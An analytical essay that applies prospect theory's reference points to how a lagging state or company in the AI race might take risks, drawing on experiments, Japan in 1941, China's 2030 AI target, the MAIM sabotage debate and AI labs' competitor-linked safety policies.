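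Diminishing sensitivity implies that people should try harder as they get closer to a goal. One more sit-up adds 2.25 units of value for someone who is one short of the goal, but only about 1.5 for someone who is ten short. Au and Feldman repeated the study in 2024 and found strong support for this prediction. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as successful in its entry for *Goals as Reference Points*. In later experiments, Larrick, Heath and Wu found that people with specific, demanding goals also took more risk than people told to do their best.

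An accurate expectation falls as the evidence gets worse, whereas a goal can stay the same, though people do revise their goals. Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger (2024), in *Does goal revision undermine self-regulation through goals?*, paid men to count zeros in tables of zeros and ones. Some set a goal five days before the task and others just before starting. The early goals were higher, and men who could revise them lowered them on average to about the level that others set just before starting.

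The original goal still seemed to matter after the men lowered it. Men who set a high goal, lowered it, and were then reminded of the lower one did more work than men who only set a goal on the day of the work. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the reference point includes both goals. The evidence is mixed, since men who set an early goal without formally revising it did not work significantly more than those who set one on the day. But it suggests that a target can still influence someone who has abandoned it.

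### Japan in 1940 and 1941

In *Balancing Risks* (2004), the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro applies a similar idea to great powers, combining prospect theory with defensive realism, the view that states mainly want security. In his balance-of-risk theory, leaders judge their country's position against the level of power, status or prestige they have come to expect for it. When they think it is falling below that level, they take risks even in distant regions that don't affect the safety of their homeland. In the article *Power Politics and the Balance of Risk* (2004), he adds that they often persist as the costs mount, and may risk conflict with other great powers to keep a failing intervention going. His cases are Germany in Morocco in 1905, the United States in Korea in 1950 and 1951, and Japan in 1940 and 1941.

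Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 without being able to win. Its government had announced a "New Order in East Asia" under Japanese leadership, the standing its leaders expected the war to bring. In September 1940, Japan moved troops into northern French Indochina, partly to cut China's supplies, and signed an alliance with Germany and Italy. In July 1941, it occupied southern Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets and stopped selling Japan oil, which cut off about 80% of its supply.

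The Americans wanted Japan to withdraw from China in exchange for lifting the embargo. Hideki Tojo, then army minister, told the cabinet in October that withdrawal would destroy the gains of the China war and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea. He became prime minister a few days later. At a conference in early November he warned that if Japan did nothing, it would become a third-class nation within two or three years. His government chose to prepare for war while continuing to negotiate, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

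Taliaferro's theory fits this sequence well. Japan's leaders compared their position with an empire in which China was subdued, which they had never had, so returning to something like their 1936 position looked like a disaster. They took each new risk to rescue the previous one. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, also uses prospect theory, with the army as the decision-maker, and argues that the decision to go to war could not be explained if Japan were a rational actor.

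By the autumn of 1941, Japan's leaders saw only two alternatives to war: running out of oil or giving up the empire on the Asian mainland. Naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the American fleet's size in 1941 to about 30% in 1944, as the United States built new ships. A state that is sure to be weaker later has a reason to fight now, whatever its reference point. Japanese planners also hoped that Germany would defeat Britain, which might persuade the Americans to accept a compromise.

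The two explanations require different minimum chances of success. Suppose Japan's leaders expected to fall to 20 points on an index like the trailing power's if they did nothing, and thought that war would bring them either the 50 points they had planned on or zero. If they judged war by its average result, it would be worth fighting only if the chance of success was above 40%. Under the 1992 formulas, leaders who measure gains and losses from 50 would fight if it was above about 24%. So prospect theory is needed to explain the decision only if they thought their chances were fairly poor. They don't seem to have settled on a number. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, was confident about the first two years of a war but would not predict what came after.

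A third explanation is that the way Japan's government worked could have led it into war with the United States even if no leader found the gamble attractive. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's book *Japan 1941*, describes leaders with very different views who reached a fragile consensus while each institution pursued its own interests. Hotta argues that the leaders avoided confronting one another and kept their doubts to themselves, and she rejects the claim that the United States cornered Japan.

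Japan's fear of decline explains the timing of the attack without a psychological theory. The idea that Japan saw its position as a loss is most useful for explaining why the government refused to leave China, even though leaving might have restored its oil supply. But the army also had its own interest in staying, so the case supports Taliaferro's theory without showing that the theory is needed to explain the refusal.

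### China's target for 2030

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, to lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and to lead in AI theory, technology and applications generally by 2030, when it would be a main centre of AI innovation. It also called for the core AI industry to grow to 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

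U.S. intelligence agencies wrote in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, according to the security news site The Cipher Brief. China's own wording of the 2030 target doesn't name the United States or say how leadership would be measured. Its figures for 2030 are for the size of industries, with more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion yuan for related industries. By official estimates, the core industry passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025.

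Chinese leaders seem to expect less than they aim for. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to face up to the gap and redouble their efforts. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released its V4 model. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, people who acknowledge a gap should feel little loss when it turns out to be about the size they expected. But if their reference point is the 2017 goal, they have been in the loss domain all along.

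Later plans emphasise measures on which China could do better. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The party leadership's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for widespread use of AI, as well as extraordinary measures to master key technologies such as chips. The Cipher Brief, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%. If Beijing defines leadership by AI use, it could announce in 2030 that it had met its target even if American models were still ahead.

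China has stopped promoting a target before while continuing to work towards it. Under "Made in China 2025", an industrial policy announced in 2015, planners aimed for China to produce 70% of the chips it uses by 2025. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated the share at about 16% in 2020. By then the premier had stopped mentioning the policy in his annual report, probably more because it had alarmed Washington than because China was falling short. The effort continued, and in 2024 the government set up its largest chip investment fund yet, worth 344 billion yuan.

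A missed 2030 target would therefore probably lead the government to redefine success and spend more. Because it controls most of what its citizens read about the target, it could redefine success quietly more easily than a democracy could. This would be harder if American AI brought military or economic gains too visible to hide by changing the measure.

### Missed company roadmaps

Companies often miss their roadmaps, and they react in different ways. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that he expected its Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025, and Meta postponed the largest version. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of a new laboratory. It reportedly offered some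 researchers more than $100 million each.

Apple also missed a public target. It announced a more capable version of its assistant Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 it said that its own models would be based on Google's Gemini models. Unlike Meta, which increased its investment, Apple lowered its ambitions for building its own models.

The difference fits the idea that it hurts a company more to expect to lead and fail than to release a product late. But Meta and Apple also have different businesses. Apple can earn money from iPhones whoever makes the model inside them. Zuckerberg has long wanted Meta to avoid depending on other companies' technology, and Meta had the money to try again. Meta's gamble also mostly risked shareholders' money, so it is weak evidence of whether a company in its position would cut safety work.

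### A loss that has not happened yet

A power can face a loss while it still has everything it started with, as Google did after the release of ChatGPT. Suppose the trailing power measures gains and losses from its current 40 points and learns that it will drop to 30 if it does nothing. Under the 1992 prospect theory formulas, doing nothing is worth −17. An even chance of staying at 40 or dropping to 20 also averages 30, but it is worth −14, so the power prefers the gamble.

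If the power gets used to the idea of falling to 30, it makes the opposite choice. Doing nothing is then worth zero and the gamble about −5, because the possible drop to 20 counts for more than the chance of staying at 40. The expected decline is the same in both cases, but the power now measures gains and losses from the position it expects.

Kőszegi and Rabin's theory includes such a delay. In their example, someone who has long expected to receive $100 learns five minutes beforehand that she won't get it. Her beliefs change at once, but five minutes later she still feels the missing money as a loss. Heffetz suggests that the reference point may take a few minutes to adjust in an experiment with small stakes, and much longer when the stakes are high and the expectation is long-held.

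A government may therefore be most willing to gamble soon after it learns that it will fall further behind, before it has accepted this. Chinese officials might have been in that position in late 2026, when forecasts suggested that their companies' lag could grow to nine months, though there is no direct evidence that they saw it that way. Their official 2030 deadline for leading in AI could matter less than the date when they stop believing they can meet it. If they decided in 2028 that they could not, they would have two years to get used to the idea, and missing the deadline might not prompt them to gamble.

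## A rival's trajectory as the reference point

A state or company can lower its own targets, but it has little control over how fast its rival advances. Past parity and missed targets probably matter less as it gets used to its position. But a rival that keeps improving keeps raising the reference point, so a state or company that measures itself against that rival can improve every year and still feel that it is losing.

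Suppose the trailing power's index score rises from 40 to 50 over the next few years, while its rival's rises from 60 to 80. The table shows the value of the trailing power's position under the 1992 value function if the other three reference points don't change.

| Reference point | Value now, at 40 | Value later, at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Current position (40) | 0 | +8 |
| Past parity (50) | −17 | 0 |
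| Expected standing (55) | −24 | −9 |
| Rival's position (60, then 80) | −31 | −45 |

The trailing power gains ten points in every row, but in the last row it feels worse off. It would also feel worse off if it only matched the rival's growth rate. If both grew by 25%, to 50 and 75, the gap would widen from 20 points to 25 and the value would fall to −38.

The loss also shrinks whenever the rival has a setback. Suppose sabotage cuts the rival from 60 to 45, and retaliation cuts the trailing power from 40 to 35. Relative to its old position, the trailing power has lost 5, which is worth −9. Relative to the rival, the value of its position has risen from −31 to −17. With any of the other three reference points, ending up with less could never feel like an improvement.

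### Experiments on other people's earnings

In 1991, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that social comparisons can influence the reference point. Linde and Sonnemans (2011), in *Social comparison and risky choices*, tested whether another person's earnings affect risk-taking in the way prospect theory predicts. They paired 126 people in Amsterdam, nearly all students. Each pair played ten rounds of a pricing game and then saw each other's photographs, which was meant to make the partner's earnings matter.

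Each participant then chose between a riskier and a safer lottery. In one such choice, the riskier lottery offered a 67% chance of €22.40 and otherwise €4.70, and the safer one a 67% chance of €19.30 and otherwise €11.20. In one version of this choice, the partner received €22.40 whatever happened, so the participant could at best match the partner. In another, the partner received €4.70, so the participant could not end up with less than the partner.

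If people measure outcomes against their partner's earnings, every outcome in the first version is a loss or at best breaks even, so they should choose the riskier lottery. By the 1992 formulas, it is worth −9.8 and the safer one −10.5. In the second version the safer lottery is clearly better, worth 8.0 against 6.5 for the riskier one.

The participants did the opposite, though they made the same choice in both versions 74% of the time. Otherwise, they were more often cautious when their partner earned more (16% of all comparisons) than when their partner earned less (9.5%). Overall, 61 people were more cautious when they were behind and 27 when they were ahead. Neither how the pricing game had gone nor whether they liked their partner made a detectable difference.

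Schwerter (2013), in *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking*, found that people take more risk when someone else earns more. He brought men into a laboratory in Bonn two at a time and tossed a coin to decide which one would make a choice. The other man received a fixed €8 or €2. The decision-maker knew this amount when he chose his own chance of winning a prize. A higher chance meant a smaller prize. For example, he could take €3 for certain, or an 80% chance of €5.70 and otherwise nothing.

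The 34 men whose peer received €8 chose a 63% chance on average, and the 33 whose peer received €2 chose 73%. A chance of about 61% gives the best average result, so the men with the richer peer were less cautious, but on average they still took slightly less risk than would have been best.

Schwerter also ran the experiment with men who were alone. They learned that they would have received €8 or €2 if the coin had landed the other way, and this made almost no difference to the risk they took. That suggests the men in the main experiment were responding to another person's earnings rather than to the amount itself. In a later session, the men from the main experiment chose again, knowing they had an even chance of receiving a fixed amount instead of their lottery's payout, €8 for some and €2 for others. Those with the higher amount took about 7.5 percentage points more risk, so a peer's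 earnings and a person's own expectations mattered about equally.

Someone who was behind in the Amsterdam experiment could at best draw level by gambling, while a man in the Bonn experiment could choose a prize that would put him ahead. Kirchler and Kirchler (2024), in *Social Reference Points Shape Decisions under Uncertainty*, review other studies, including one by Lindskog and colleagues in which people took more risk when it could put them ahead of a peer or narrow the gap. That pattern does not fully explain the Amsterdam result, because the riskier lottery there did give people a chance to draw level.

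Linde and Sonnemans suggest another explanation. A survey by Vendrik and Woltjer found that people's satisfaction drops faster and faster as their income falls further below that of comparable households, which is the reverse of diminishing sensitivity. People who feel this way should avoid any gamble that could leave them very far behind. But in the published version of *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* (2023), Schwerter reports that diminishing sensitivity seems to play an important role in his subjects' choices.

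The disagreement over whether each further loss hurts less or more than the last matters a lot for a power that is already far behind. With diminishing sensitivity, when a rival climbs from 60 to 80, the value of the trailing power's 40 points falls from −31 to −58, which is less than twice as bad although the gap has doubled. If each further loss hurts more, the power has a strong reason to protect what it has.

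Kirchler and Kirchler tested how a richer peer affects risk-taking when the odds are unknown, as they are in AI. People online saw that a peer had earned £6 or £2, then chose how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box was worth 10p, but opening one with a hidden bomb wiped out everything. Some people knew there was one bomb, and others knew only that there were zero to two. A richer peer led people to open more boxes, and the effect was larger when they did not know the number of bombs. Kirchler and Kirchler suggest that people who want to catch up may persuade themselves that the odds are good. If governments do the same, they might underestimate the danger of rushing an AI system that nobody has tested properly.

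More of these studies find that a richer peer encourages risk-taking than find the opposite, but none offered participants more than a few tens of euros. The peer was also not competing with the participants, who couldn't harm them. The evidence supports the claim that a rival's position can affect risk-taking, but it doesn't show how strongly or, for someone far behind, in which direction.

### Status and relative gains

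In *Fighting for Status* (2017), Jonathan Renshon argues that leaders become dissatisfied when their country receives less recognition than they think it deserves. He measured recognition by the diplomats that countries send one another, and compared each state's rank in recognition with its rank in material power. States whose recognition fell further short of their power were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. This link was stronger when he compared each state with its own group of peers rather than with the whole world. Starting a conflict and winning it both tended to raise a state's standing over the next five to ten years.

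The number of embassies is a crude measure of respect, and states that feel undervalued may differ from others in ways that also make them aggressive. But the theory makes a useful prediction for AI. China's industry and electricity supply could lead its leaders to expect a higher rank in AI than it has, which would give them a grievance. Since victory brings the most prestige, a state with such a grievance has a reason to choose an opponent it can beat, which would make the leading AI power an odd target.

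Jeffrey Berejikian's *The Gains Debate* (1997) addresses an older dispute about whether states want to be better off (absolute gains) or better off than others (relative gains). He argues that the answer depends on how states see their situation. A government that sees itself as gaining settles for secure absolute gains, while one that sees itself as losing pays more attention to its relative position.

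Under this theory, a loss frame makes a government compare itself with its rival, whereas in the index example the comparison creates the loss. If both effects exist, they could reinforce each other. A government disappointed by missing its own target might start to watch its rival more closely, and then see itself as much further behind. That would help explain why a comparison with a rival could become important quite suddenly, although nobody seems to have tested this with governments.

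### Would a trailing power sabotage the leader?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". It argues that a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would threaten to sabotage the project. The state could hack the computers to spoil a training run or physically attack data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

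The claim's most basic premise is that a lead in AI can become decisive. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists as the paper's starting point the idea that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that AI progress has no finish line and competitors can copy the leader. It puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at only two to three months, well below most other estimates. Even a lead of a few months could grow quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development, though nobody knows whether it would.

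A trailing power also has to believe that the lead will be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Chinese officials and engineers don't seem to share the American sense of urgency. In September, Mint (2026) carried a Wall Street Journal report which found that people in China's top laboratories and regulators did not think they had yet built anything comparable to a nuclear weapon, and that some engineers regarded an AI apocalypse as a distant concern. A government that shares this view has much less reason to attack an American data centre, even if it resents being behind.

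The third premise is that the trailing power can see the decisive lead coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Labs can keep their best models in-house for months, so a rival has to guess how far ahead they are. Governments have guessed badly before. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. A power that uses its rival's trajectory as a reference point can therefore feel a large loss only because it has overestimated the rival's lead.

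Even if a trailing power sees the threat, it may have no acceptable way to stop it. Better hardware and algorithms keep reducing the resources needed to build a given system, one reason *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any such standoff would be temporary. Sabotage would probably delay a well-funded project rather than end it, and the leader could retaliate, possibly with better cyber weapons that its AI helped make.

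History only partly supports the idea that great powers refuse to stay behind. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers threatened with falling behind have sometimes started preventive wars, and Japan's attack in 1941 could count as one. But the Soviet Union lived with an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and responded by spying on the American programme and building its own bomb.

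Most attacks on nuclear programmes have been carried out by states with nuclear weapons against states without them. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Iran's 1980 raid on the same Iraqi reactor is an exception, but the two countries were already at war. These cases suggest that preventive action (sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before its advantage grows) appeals more to a leader who wants to stay ahead than to someone who is behind and would have to attack a stronger rival.

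*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies this argument to the United States as well, suggesting that Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if China were about to gain such an advantage first.

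This argument is about survival. Like Japan's fear of decline in 1941, it explains a gamble even if the trailing power doesn't use its rival's position as a reference point. The comparison with the rival matters in its own right only if the trailing power would object to the rival's advance even when that advance left the trailing power safe and richer. The phrase "will not accept a large disadvantage" covers both motives, but they call for different remedies. A credible promise of safety might satisfy a power that fears for its survival, but not one that minds being second.

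### Which race to measure

A trailing power that compares itself with a rival still has to decide what to compare. Suppose it scores 40 to its rival's 60 on AI models but 70 to 50 on the use of AI in industry. The two are level if it weights both measures equally, but it is behind if it gives models more weight and ahead if it gives industry more.

China's position against the United States varies in just this way:

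| Measure | China's position |
|---|---|
| Most capable models | Behind |
| Computing power of AI labs | Far behind |
| Open-weight models | Ahead |
| Industrial robots | Ahead, with 54% of the world's new installations in 2024 |
| Electricity | Ahead, with more than twice America's output |

The robot figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics. Robots and power stations affect how much a country can do with AI. A data centre needs electricity, and a factory that already runs on robots can more easily start using a new model.

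According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy focus. This could be practical, since a country short of chips gets more from spreading cheap models than from trying to build the largest one. It could also make being behind easier to bear. The political scientists Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko call it "social creativity" when a lower-ranked state seeks recognition in a different area instead of competing where it is weak. Either way, a government that thinks it is winning the race that matters has less reason to gamble.

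But officials in Beijing also describe AI as a contest with the United States. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. According to Mint, a top Chinese official wrote that weekend that AI was the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and, in the reporters' paraphrase, the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign adversaries could use AI to threaten Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure and the military. A foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival.

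These statements are consistent with the idea that China is running several races. Someone can believe that AI is the main arena of rivalry and still measure success by adoption, as Beijing's recent plans do. The speakers also have different jobs. A security ministry has reason to watch the most dangerous American systems, whereas an industry ministry is more likely to count robots. So the Chinese government may have more than one reference point, and which one matters may depend on which officials take part in a decision.

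China's behaviour suggests that a rival's advance can change what it pays attention to. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws automatically, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August, Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. A month earlier, its co-founder, Tang Jie, had told staff the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for safety work.

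The reaction to Mythos is the best evidence here that Beijing measures itself against American progress, but a tool that can break into China's computer systems is a threat whatever reference point Beijing uses. The response was to build an equivalent, which most governments in its position would do and which is far less dangerous than sabotage.

The United States also judges its position by its rival's, although its models are ahead. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader, warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", and criticises the idea of a race that must be won at all costs. If each government treats the other's progress as its own loss, neither can feel secure, because each step that reassures one alarms the other.

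### Companies that tie their promises to competitors

AI companies have written this kind of comparison into their policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened this commitment so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

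Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore face different obligations under such a rule, depending on which is ahead. The leading companies are now so close together that perhaps none has a significant lead, in which case the commitment to pause would hardly ever apply.

If Anthropic's leaders judge gains and losses relative to their competitors' position, pausing while level means accepting a sure loss, and we would expect them to resist it. Their own argument, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that a pause by one company does little good if less careful companies carry on. Both explanations predict the same policy unless a pause by Anthropic alone would clearly reduce the danger, for instance because only its model had a particular hazardous ability. In that case, leaders concerned only with safety would pause, while leaders who could not bear to fall behind would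 look for reasons not to.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition depends on how a rival behaves rather than how far ahead it is. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the level of risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

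The reasoning is that once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one adds less danger. That is true in some cases, but the rule makes the least careful company's behaviour the baseline for everyone who adopts it. If one company lowers its safeguards, a second can relax its own until they are only slightly stricter than the first's, and a third can then relax too. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

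In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta ended up misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence were possible in three years and Meta had built as if it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position on what he expected to be the most important new technology.

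Zuckerberg was comparing two possible losses, and he minded being late more. This fits a reference point set by competitors, but a simple calculation could also justify his preference. Suppose superintelligence has a one-in-four chance of arriving early, and Meta wastes $200 billion if it doesn't. Spending the money is then worthwhile on average if being late would cost Meta more than $600 billion, about a third of what the company was worth at the time. Someone who expected AI to transform advertising and social media could easily believe that.

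Zuckerberg also controls a majority of Meta's votes, so his own reference point can become the company's. Most companies in this race face several rivals. In experiments by Rohde and Rohde that Kirchler and Kirchler discuss, other people's earnings had less influence when participants had several people to compare themselves with. These companies may therefore be less affected by their rank than China or the United States, each of which has one obvious rival.

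## Which reference point makes a trailing power willing to gamble

So far the trailing power has mostly stayed at 40 points on the index while its reference point moved. Suppose it can now either keep its 40 points for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of rising to 60, its rival's present score, and falling to 20. The gamble averages 40, so a power that cared only about the average would be indifferent between the two.

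If the reference point is past parity, at 50, keeping 40 is a loss of 10, worth −17.1 under the 1992 value function. If the gamble succeeds, the power ends up 10 points above parity, worth +7.6. If it fails, the power ends up 30 points below, worth −44.9. With even odds, the gamble is worth −18.6, which is worse than −17.1, so the power keeps what it has. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure score with the same value, is 38.9, so the power would give up to 1.1 points to avoid the gamble.

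| Reference point | Keep 40 | Gamble, plain probabilities | Certainty equivalent | Gamble, weighted probabilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position (40) | 0 | −8.7 | 35.3 | −8.4 | Keep 40 |
| Past parity (50) | −17.1 | −18.6 | 38.9 | −17.2 | Keep 40 |
| Expected standing (55) | −24.4 | −23.6 | 40.5 | −21.6 | Gamble |
| Rival now (60) | −31.4 | −28.9 | 41.8 | −26.2 | Gamble |
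| Rival later (80) | −57.8 | −57.0 | 40.6 | −54.6 | Gamble |

Values can be compared within a row but not between rows, because each row uses a different reference point. The weighted column uses the 1992 weighting function. Weighting changes none of the five choices, though it leaves the two options nearly tied when the reference point is past parity.

The power strongly prefers not to gamble if it measures gains and losses from its current position, and only slightly prefers not to if it measures them from past parity. It gambles under the other three reference points, and its preference for gambling is strongest when it measures from its rival's present score.

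The effect is modest. With plain probabilities, the certainty equivalent runs from 35.3 to 41.8, about 6.5 points in a gamble whose outcomes lie 40 points apart. Most of that range comes from the power's caution when it counts from its current position, which puts the certainty equivalent 4.7 points below the gamble's average. Counting from the rival's score puts it only 1.8 points above the average. In this example, seeing its position as a loss mostly removes the power's usual caution and gives it only a slight taste for risk.

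The effect looks larger when measured as the minimum chance of success the power would require before gambling. A power that compared only average outcomes would require 50%.

| Reference point | Lowest acceptable chance, plain | Lowest acceptable chance, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Current position (40) | 69% | 79% |
| Past parity (50) | 53% | 50% |
| Expected standing (55) | 49% | 42% |
| Rival now (60) | 46% | 36% |
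| Rival later (80) | 48% | 40% |

The 36% agrees with a curve that Tversky and Kahneman drew from their estimates, on which a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a gamble with a 64% chance of losing $200 and a 36% chance of losing nothing.

A power with a reference point of 60 would gamble on a project with a 45% chance of success, at least with weighted probabilities, but a power with a reference point of 50 would not. Leaders rarely know their chances that precisely, and a power whose reference point is past parity will also gamble if it wrongly thinks its chance is 60%. Optimism about the odds can therefore matter as much as the reference point.

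### When a loss leads to a gamble

The gamble appeals most to a power whose reference point is 60, because success would bring it exactly there. If its reference point is 50, half of the possible gain lies above that level, where each additional point is worth much less. If its reference point is 80, success still leaves it 20 points short. The value function is nearly straight that far below the reference point, so the gamble has little advantage over staying put.

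The gamble a trailing power prefers depends on its reference point. If it measures itself against past parity, an even chance of 50 or 30 is worth −15.7, compared with −17.1 for keeping 40, so it takes this smaller bet. If it measures itself against 80, its best option is an even chance of 80 or nothing. That gamble is worth −53.2, compared with −57.8 for keeping 40, and the power would want a guaranteed 43.6 points to give it up. The further the reference point is above the current position, the larger the gamble needed to reach it, so a power that measures itself against a rival's future score could prefer to risk everything.

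In *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) gave hypothetical choices much like these to 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands. A computer first offered each manager a choice between a sure loss and an even chance of losing either twice as much or nothing, which is the choice facing a power that counts from 60. It then varied the odds until the manager had no preference between the two. Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 71% took risks to avoid a loss.

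Some of the executives were deciding for their company, with millions of dollars at stake. Laughhunn and colleagues told them that a $20 million loss would cause a severe cash shortage and possibly bankruptcy, then offered 75 of them gambles that included that loss. The researchers report that 64% switched to avoiding risk. That can't be 64% of all 75, because only 55% of them had been taking risks beforehand. The figure is probably either the share of the earlier risk-takers who switched or the share of all 75 who ended up avoiding risk.

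The result is evidence against the prediction that a power whose reference point is 80 would stake everything on an even chance, although the executives made their choices in an experiment, with no real company at risk. The 1992 value function gives ruin no special weight, and losing the last ten points reduces value less than losing the first ten. The executives seem to have treated bankruptcy as different in kind from other losses, and a government would probably see the destruction of its country the same way.

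People facing losses are most likely to take risks when their current course leads to a sure loss, success would roughly restore their reference point without going far beyond it, and failure is survivable. A small chance of a very bad outcome also affects their choices differently from an even chance of one.

### A small chance of ruin

Suppose the gamble has a 95% chance of a small improvement, to 42.1 points, and a 5% chance of zero. It still averages 40.

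| Reference point | Keep 40 | Gamble, plain probabilities | Gamble, weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position (40) | 0 | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Past parity (50) | −17.1 | −16.7 | −20.2 |
| Expected standing (55) | −24.4 | −24.1 | −27.5 |
| Rival now (60) | −31.4 | −31.2 | −34.5 |
| Rival later (80) | −57.8 | −57.7 | −60.8 |

With plain probabilities, the power accepts this gamble by a very small margin from every reference point except its current position. With weighted probabilities, it refuses from all five, because the 5% chance of ruin counts as 11%. It would rather settle for a sure score of about 38 than gamble. When a loss frame leads it to accept a 50% chance of losing half its points, it still refuses a 5% chance of losing them all.

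The reference point still affects how much the power would want in return for the risk. With weighted probabilities, a power that counts from 60 would take the 5% risk if the likely outcome were 44.6 points instead of 42.1. A power that counts from its current 40 would want 50.8. Seeing itself as behind therefore leads a power to accept a catastrophic risk for a smaller gain, but doesn't make the risk attractive at fair odds.

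The 1992 experiment offers some direct evidence on small chances of large losses. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $2, and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, an average loss of $4. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment at Beijing University in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income. These students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payoff. That result concerns gains, but it suggests that higher stakes do not make people treat small probabilities accurately.

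People may also ignore a small danger instead of overweighting it. A power that ignores the 5% chance of ruin sees a choice between 40 points and 42.1, and takes the gamble whatever its reference point, even if that is its current position. If the chance of disaster is small enough, whether leaders think about it at all may matter more than whether they feel they are losing.

How leaders learn about the danger could affect whether they gamble. People give small probabilities too much weight in experiments that state the odds. But many studies in which people discover the odds by sampling have found that they give rare events too little weight, according to a review by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*. National leaders have experienced decades of international crises without a nuclear war, and AI companies have released many models without losing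 control of one. If leaders judge from that record, they may treat either disaster as impossible, whereas a briefing that puts the chance at 2% might make them very cautious. Nobody has tested this with the people who would decide.

A trailing power also has less reason to be careful if it believes its rival is reckless, because adding to an existing danger is easier to accept than creating a new one. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a rise in probability from zero to 10% has more effect than a rise from 30% to 40%. Suppose the trailing power thinks that its rival's AI has a 5% chance of ruining everyone, whatever the trailing power does. Its reference point is 60, and it can raise the chance of ruin to 10% in return for a slightly higher likely score, with the average unchanged. By the weighted formula it still refuses, but the gap between the two options shrinks from 3.1 units of value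 to 0.4. If the existing danger is 10% and the gamble raises it to 15%, the trailing power accepts.

### Which results depend on the numbers

These results use estimates from 25 students, and later research found different values. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates and found an average loss aversion coefficient of 1.955, somewhat below 2.25. Two earlier reviews found less loss aversion, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). One found a coefficient of 1.31 across 17 studies of financial lotteries. The other found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of consumer choice.

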